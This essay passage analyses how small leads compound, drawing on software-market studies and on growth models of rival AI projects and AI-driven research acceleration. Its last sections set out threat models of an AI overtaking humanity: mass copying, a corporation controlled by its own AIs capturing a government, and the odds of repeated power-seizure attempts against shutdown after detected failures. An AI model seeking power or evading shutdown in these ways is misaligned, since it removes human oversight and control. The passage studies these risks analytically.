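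Market leads can last for decades. Advertising Age reported that 19 of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923 still led them in 1983. Golder and Tellis could identify the first seller in 12 of those markets, and only one of the 12, Crisco shortening, was still the leader. Most of the companies with lasting leads were later entrants that were ahead once the market was large.

### Quality against network size

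Computer products should be especially prone to lock-in, because people need to exchange files and use compatible programs. In *Does Quality Win?*, Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009) studied 19 such markets in the 1980s and 1990s, including word processors, web browsers and microprocessors. They had two trained raters score each product's quality every year, on a scale from 2 to 10, using reviews in computer magazines. They measured network size as a product's accumulated market share over the previous three years, because users typically bought or upgraded software about that often.

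In the spreadsheet market, Microsoft's Excel overtook Lotus in quality in 1989 and in market share in 1993. WordPerfect overtook WordStar in quality in 1985 and in share in 1989, and then lost both leads to Microsoft Word. On average, a product became the market leader 2.2 years after it became the better one.

Tellis and colleagues found 34 cases in which one product overtook another in market share:

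| Quality of the product that gained the lead | Cases |
|---|---|
| Overtook its rival in quality in an earlier year | 17 |
| Was already better | 7 |
| Overtook its rival in quality in the same year | 6 |
| No connection with quality | 4 |

Quality was connected with 30 of the 34 changes in the lead, or 88%. If quality had no effect, the product that gained the lead would still be the better one about half the time, but 88% is far more than half. In a separate analysis of how long challengers took to overtake the leader, each extra point of quality advantage raised the odds of overtaking in a given year by 37%, while relative network size had no significant effect. In regressions on market share, both quality and network size mattered.

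Tellis and colleagues argue that network effects can even help the better product. Some buyers compare quality themselves and others copy their coworkers, so good choices spread. But this requires enough careful buyers. Suppose each copier picks whichever product is more common among three randomly chosen users, and all other buyers pick the better one. By the influence-curve test, an inferior product can keep a lasting majority if more than eight in nine buyers are copiers. If copiers follow the market leader instead, it can do so when just over half of buyers are copiers.

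The average market leader lasted 3.8 years, which suggests rapid turnover, although the figure understates how long some leads lasted. For nearly every market, the calculation divides the number of years observed by the number of leaders. Excel took the lead in spreadsheets in 1993, but the calculation counts its lead only until 1998, when the data end.

The 34 changes are also not independent tests. By the end of the data, Microsoft products led half of the 16 markets in which Tellis and colleagues identified a final leader. Microsoft also owned the main PC operating system, and the study does not account for the advantage of selling or installing products together. But Microsoft's personal finance program lost to Quicken, which had better reviews, so this advantage was not always decisive.

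### Measuring quality apart from success

Reviewers may rate a product highly partly because it is popular. The scoring guide in Tellis and colleagues' appendix makes this problem worse, because it describes the top score as "A market leader that offers exceptional performance". Saying that a product had a very good chance of establishing a new standard also counted towards that score. Some of the measured quality could therefore be popularity, or a reviewer's correct guess about future popularity.

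Tellis and colleagues tested whether success led to better reviews. A product's quality score helped predict its market share the following year, but its market share did not help predict the following year's quality score. This makes it less likely that reviewers were simply following sales, though they may still have reacted to a product's growth within the year or favoured products they expected to succeed.

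Survivor bias affects this study too. It covers only two or three brands in each market, those successful enough for market researchers to track. A better product that never gained enough users to attract attention would not appear, and that is what happens to the losing technology in Arthur's model. The study is therefore good evidence that established products could lose a large lead to a better, well-known rival, but much weaker evidence of how often excellent but obscure products failed.

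In the commentary *Quality May Not Win*, Ratchford (2009) called the evidence for software compelling, but noted that a substantial body of theory predicts that network effects can keep better products out. In *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, Gretz and Basuroy (2013) tested the findings on the US video game industry from 1995 to 2007. They confirmed that quality and network size both affect market share, but found that the effects vary over the life of a product generation. A challenger's chances may therefore depend on when it enters the market as well as on its quality.

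### AI developers since 2023

In 2023, OpenAI had the strongest public language model and the most popular chatbot. By November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

ChatGPT had meanwhile grown from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI reported 1.2 billion across all its products in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). The gap between the two companies is larger than these totals suggest, because someone who opens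 an app once a month counts as a monthly user but usually not as a weekly one.

So the developer of the best-ranked model did not have the most users. This is weak evidence of lock-in, partly because the user totals date from September and October, before the November ranking, so they can't show how people responded to it. In the older software markets, a better product needed about two years to take the lead. Switching chatbots is much easier than replacing an office's software, but if the top position changes every few months, users have little reason to switch to the leading model, since another might be ahead by the time they did.

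The ranking may also measure abilities that most users don't need. A model that is better at difficult scientific or programming problems may be no better at drafting an email, and many people use free versions that don't include a developer's strongest model. User totals have the opposite weakness, because they count someone who asks one question a week the same as a programmer who uses a model all day. A developer could lead in demanding professional work with far fewer users than its rivals.

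Both companies' totals grew by roughly half in about a year. Linear feedback between equally fit competitors would produce similar percentage growth on average, but so would a general rise in AI use. Google could also promote Gemini through its search engine and phone software, so Gemini's growth doesn't show that an unknown company with an equally good model could have done the same.

Three years of history support only limited conclusions. A rival reached a billion people despite OpenAI's early lead in users, and OpenAI did not quickly lose users when it lost the top-ranked model. It is too early to tell whether a developer that stayed ahead in quality for several years would eventually take the lead in users, as Excel did. User totals also don't show switching, since a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts once for each. Records that followed the same people and businesses through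 several changes in the top-ranked model would be much more informative, especially if they separated those who chose a model for its quality from those who used the one that came with their phone or office software.

The older software markets may also be a poor guide to the next few years. AI developers increasingly use their models to help build the next ones, whereas Lotus could not use its spreadsheet to develop a better one.

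## Models of rival AI projects with a small lead

If AI systems help to build their successors, a small lead could widen by itself. Which project is slightly ahead, and whether ability or luck put it there, would then matter a great deal. Nobody has observed the outcome of such a contest, so the arguments rely on models of it. Most of these models concern a multipolar scenario, in which several AI systems or AI-equipped actors compete and none dominates at the start.

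### A race between noisy growth rates

Suppose two AI projects start level and one grows faster by Δg a year on average. Both also have good and bad years, because a training run fails or someone finds a better method. Let σ be the standard deviation of the luck in one year's change in the gap, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the first project to become *K* times as large as its rival wins, the faster one wins with probability

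1/(1 + exp(−2 · Δg · ln K / σ²))

This is the standard formula for a random walk with steady drift between two barriers. The table uses an illustrative value of σ = 0.3, which means that luck changes the ratio between the projects by more than about 30% in about one year out of three. All the figures are worked calculations.

| Lead that decides the race | Faster project has a 10-point edge | Faster project has a 2-point edge |
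|---|---|---|
| Twofold | wins 82%, after 4.5 years on average | wins 58%, after 5.3 years |
| Tenfold | wins 99%, after 23 years | wins 74%, after 54 years |

The faster project is more likely to win a longer race because its edge grows in proportion to time, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of time. With a 10-point edge, skill contributes 0.1 to the gap in the first year and luck typically contributes 0.3. After nine years, both figures are 0.9. The faster project has a 63% chance of being ahead after one year, 84% after nine and 95% after 25. Anything that settles the race early, such as a government choosing a single supplier, makes luck matter more.

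A head start, by contrast, matters less when the winner needs a larger lead. If two projects grow at the same average rate and one starts 10% larger, the larger one wins 57% of the time when a twofold lead is enough, but only 52% of the time when the winner needs a tenfold lead.

Faster progress alone doesn't change the odds. If everything happens ten times as fast, the race ends ten times sooner, but the tenfold increases in Δg and σ² cancel out in the formula.

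A large stake protects against luck in the urn but not here, because a failed training run sets back the whole project. A chip shortage that hits both projects equally leaves the gap between them unchanged, so σ should include only the luck they don't share.

### More than two projects

With several rivals, the best project has to be luckier than all of them. The next table shows how often it is the largest after four and a half years, if all the other projects are equally fast and each project's luck is independent. The figures are again worked calculations, with the noise between any two projects still at 0.3.

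| Number of projects | Best has a 10-point edge | Best has a 2-point edge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 63% | 39% |
| 5 | 49% | 25% |
| 10 | 34% | 13% |

With a 10-point edge, the best of ten projects is more likely to lead than any other, since each of the others leads only about 7% of the time. But the leader is more likely than not to be one of the nine slower projects. After 18 years, the best project would lead 67% of the time, so a crowded field also needs a long contest before the best project is likely to be ahead.

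### Growth that accelerates

In this race, being larger doesn't make a project grow faster in percentage terms. With accelerating growth it does. A simple version is

dY/dt = kY²

where *Y* is a project's size and *k* is a constant. The percentage growth rate is then *kY*, which doubles whenever the project doubles. This is the urn with β = 2, but without the luck.

If the leader starts *L* times as large as its rival and has since grown by a factor of *G*, the equation implies that it is now

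1 + (L − 1)G

times as large. A 10% lead therefore becomes a twofold lead once the leader has grown tenfold, an elevenfold lead after hundredfold growth, and a 101-fold lead after thousandfold growth.

Most of this widening comes at the end. If the smaller project initially grows by 10% a year and the leader by 11%, the leader is 22% ahead after five years, 83% ahead after eight and 11 times as large after nine. Yet throughout this time, the smaller project reaches each size about 11 months after the leader did.

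Luck can easily upset a lead like this near the start. With σ = 0.3, the project with the 10% head start has only roughly a 57% chance of finishing first in this nine-year race. If growth starts ten times as fast and the race takes less than a year, its chance is about 71%, because bad luck has less time to cancel the head start. This assumes that the yearly noise stays the same.

### Whether a leader could outgrow everyone else

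Tom Davidson applies the accelerating equation to whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asks whether the leading country in AI could, without attacking anyone, reach a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

For about the past century, output in the leading economies has grown roughly exponentially, so a country eight times as large as another stays eight times as large. Davidson expects this to change after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in his scenario automates both mental and physical work. A country could then turn output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would keep rising. If every country followed the same growth equation without trading or copying, the largest would end up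 with more than 99% of world output. Davidson calls these ideas speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

His equation has no noise term, so the country with the largest economy when the acceleration begins always wins. Omitting noise is reasonable for chance events inside a country of millions of people, which mostly average out, but a war or a bad national policy would not average out. The equation also does not account for differences in skill, since it uses the same *k* for every country.

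#### Trade and alliances

A country that grows alone gives up trade. The United States has about 25% of world output, and if the other countries traded with each other, they would form a bloc of 75% that grew faster. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. With its allies, the United States already has more than half.

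No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on steps carried out in many countries, and a country that cut itself off would have to rediscover how to do much of this work. Davidson answers that a leader could separate gradually. Even if a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would keep its majority. If output then doubled every year or faster, the loss would also be brief.

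The same arithmetic applies to AI projects. Suppose one project has 40% of the total resources and two others have 30% each. If all three work alone under the accelerating equation, the largest project's lead grows. If the two smaller projects pool all their resources, they start 50% ahead of the largest, and by the time they have grown tenfold, they are six times its size.

Alliances can be hard to hold together, though. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom join up and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, so people who foresee this might refuse to join. He doesn't think this would stop a single country, whose government can prevent a breakaway, or a bloc with a strong shared ideology. Competing companies usually have no common authority to prevent a breakaway and no strong shared ideology.

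#### How much of the progress stays private

Davidson thinks the most serious objection is that followers can copy discoveries the leader has to make itself. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades this way. In AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques, and anyone who can buy access to a model can train another one on its outputs.

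Davidson also expects American AI companies to sell their services to foreign factories, because most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States. The new robots would be built abroad. A government could ban these sales, but its companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese rivals. He therefore thinks a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, and he is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

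Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, reached a related conclusion by finding a mistake in his own work. In 2019 he had argued that one AI project could gain a decisive advantage even if progress was gradual. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) restates the argument in these steps:

1. During the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of 30 years would probably have been enough to dominate the world.
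2. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between 0.3 and 3 years should be enough.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today.
4. A project has a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for a few years by hoarding its discoveries.

Kokotajlo rejected the last step because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project is three years ahead when the field produces 100 ideas a year, so it has 300 ideas that its rivals lack. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, those 300 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. The lead time needed for dominance also becomes ten times shorter, so the speed-up brings the project no closer to dominance. To stay three years ahead, it would have to hoard 3,000 ideas.

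If the leading project makes all its own discoveries, as in the accelerating race, its lead stays at 11 months. But if it finds 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from public research, its rivals speed up almost as much as it does. Kokotajlo concluded, "My original argument was wrong." He still thinks that if a single company did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a rapid transition lasting several years, this would probably be enough for a decisive advantage.

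His model has no random element, so the project that starts with the most ideas stays ahead. If discoveries came unpredictably, a lucky breakthrough could change the order, especially between projects that rely mostly on the same public research and so have few private ideas.

### When gaps close and when they widen

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, combines copying and feedback in one model. It follows the gaps between a leading and a following bloc in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in their computing hardware. When hardware is plentiful, and once any temporary advantages have faded, the first two gaps change as follows:

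change in quality gap = λ₁ × quality gap + β × use gap

change in use gap = ρ × quality gap + λ₂ × use gap

In these equations, β isn't the feedback exponent but the strength of learning from use, and ρ is how much better AI increases use. A negative λ₁ means that the quality gap shrinks by itself as the follower copies. At −0.14, it halves every five years. A positive λ₁ means that the gap widens by itself because the leader uses its better AI to improve its AI. In Sytsma's simulations, λ₂ is always negative. The gaps then close only if λ₁ is also negative and

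λ₁λ₂ > βρ

For the blocs to converge, copying has to outweigh the loop in which better AI leads to more use and more use leads to better AI. In one of Sytsma's examples, λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The blocs converge because λ₁λ₂ (0.0625) is greater than βρ (0.005). In another, λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. Here λ₁λ₂ (0.04) is less than βρ (0.81), so the gaps widen, although each gap would close on its own.

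A shortage of hardware slows the leader, but its rivals still may not catch up, because a richer bloc can buy more hardware, learn more from using it and become richer still.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with parameters drawn from wide ranges. Around 20% of the runs converged. Between 39% and 62% led to a hundredfold gap in income within 20 years, depending on how long the leader's initial advantage lasted and how quickly investment responded. AI progress was self-reinforcing (λ₁ was positive) in 96% of the runs that reached this gap.

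The overall figure depends mostly on the range Sytsma chose for λ₁, so these percentages aren't forecasts. Sytsma drew λ₁ uniformly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which meant that progress was set to be self-reinforcing in about five runs in eight before the simulation began. The reported totals imply that about 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The top of the range depends on an assumption that a quarter of the leader's speed-up would survive copying.

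The size of λ₁ matters as much as its sign. If nothing else affects the quality gap, a 10% lead grows to about 30% in ten years when λ₁ is 0.1, and to a more than hundredfold lead in eight years when λ₁ is 0.5.

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower reacts once the leader's income is five times its own. The strongest measures, which restricted the leader's research, computing and investment together, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing progress but only 12% of the cases with it. So the gap becomes practically irreversible well before it is extreme, but only when progress is self-reinforcing.

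Sytsma's model varies its parameters between runs but has no random shocks within a run. The leader also never starts behind in any of the three gaps. The model can therefore show when a lead would last, but not how often a slightly weaker bloc would take the lead by chance and keep it. In the runs that diverge, even a tiny lead eventually becomes very large, so an accident just before the feedback starts could decide the outcome.

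### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The strongest evidence for a self-reinforcing mechanism comes from a visit by the AI evaluation group METR to Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

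Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a best estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement on Anthropic's own capability index, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

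Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

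In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities in an interview published on November 29.

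Those two statements can both be true. If research gets harder as the easier improvements run out, researchers may need AI help just to keep progress steady. AI would then be a major factor without speeding progress up. The same explanation could apply to Anthropic in future if the difficulty of research grows faster than the usefulness of AI.

A developer can speed up without widening its lead. If Anthropic and Google both doubled their pace, neither would gain months on the other, and a lead that came from a fixed stock of private ideas would become shorter. If only Anthropic doubled its pace, it would gain on Google each year by about a year of progress at the old pace. The top ranking has changed hands since 2023, so the rankings don't yet show one developer steadily pulling away. None of this evidence measures λ₁, which would require comparing how several developers' leads change over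 time.

Acceleration can end too soon to produce dominance. In the accelerating equation, if growth stops being self-reinforcing after a tenfold increase, a project that began with a 10% lead is only twice as large as its rival. Davidson says that a leader that reached the limits of technology would also stop growing while others caught up. He thinks it could avoid this by claiming resources in space before its rivals do, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

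### An AI of roughly human ability facing humanity

Davidson writes about countries and companies, and Sytsma assumes that AI systems stay under human control, so neither models a contest between AI and humanity. Applying their equations to one is an extrapolation, but it shows which advantages would matter.

An AI that is 10% more capable than a person but controls only as much as one person does is a newcomer with a tiny stake facing a huge incumbent. Feedback of β = 2 favours the side with the larger product of fitness and stake, so a 10% edge can't make up for a stake billions of times smaller. Under linear feedback, the AI would eventually overtake the incumbent, but too late to matter in practice.

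Unlike a person, an AI can be copied. A Google DeepMind report on the path from AGI to superintelligence describes a scenario in which 1,000 human-level copies increase tenfold every year, reaching 100 million in five years, according to the Chinese-language 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026). The report also describes copies that think a hundred times as fast as people.

If this growth continued, there would be as many copies as people in the world, roughly eight billion, after about 6.9 years. If each copy worked fast enough to do the work of 100 people, the copies would match humanity's total thinking after 4.9 years. Making each copy 10% more capable would bring the date forward by only about two weeks, so in this calculation a modest edge in ability matters very little compared with the rate of copying.

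These totals overstate the AI's position. The copies run on chips that people own, so they add to the chip owners' stake unless the AI gains control of the hardware. Other developers can also run copies of their own models. And copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so one flaw could defeat all 100 million at once.

Controlling an economy also takes physical capital, not just intelligence. Davidson considers a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest within nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month. He expects capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years even if nobody else grew. He later added that such rapid doubling was more plausible after a burst of AI-driven software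 progress, but he thinks a single company is unlikely to succeed.

Growth may not be the only route to dominance. Kokotajlo points out that small groups have often gained control of much larger ones. He imagines a corporation, probably already controlled by its own AIs, that takes over a government through lobbying and activism instead of outgrowing or fighting it. In the urn model, this would mean capturing the incumbent's stake in one step instead of slowly overtaking it. None of the growth models can be used to estimate how likely this is.

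### Repeated attempts

How far a small edge helps also depends on what a failure costs. Suppose an AI with a 10% edge competes for one unit at a time against a rival with almost unlimited resources. It wins a unit 52.4% of the time and otherwise loses one, and it is out of the contest when it has none left. By the standard formula for a gambler's ruin, its chance of never losing everything is

1 − (1/1.1)^s

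where *s* is its starting stake. That is 9% with one unit, 61% with ten and 99% with 50. If it instead staked everything on each round, it would have to win ten times in a row to turn one unit into about a thousand, and its chance of doing so would be 0.16%. Many small contests favour the more able side, while a few large ones favour luck, as in the noisy race.

An attempt to seize power may be closer to a single large bet. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If people shut the AI down after any failure, its overall chance of success is 1%. If each failure has only a 50% chance of leading to a shutdown, and the AI otherwise keeps trying, its overall chance is about 2%. If each failure has a 10% chance of leading to a shutdown, its overall chance is about 9%. If failures have no consequences, an AI that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

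Attempts by copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent, because a plan that fails for one copy will often fail for the others. People can also learn from failures they detect, which makes the next attempt less likely to succeed. But shutting down one system doesn't stop attempts by other developers' systems, and a success might be irreversible. Under these assumptions, a 10% edge in ability that raised each attempt's chance of success from 1% to 1.1% would matter far less than whether people noticed failures and acted on them.
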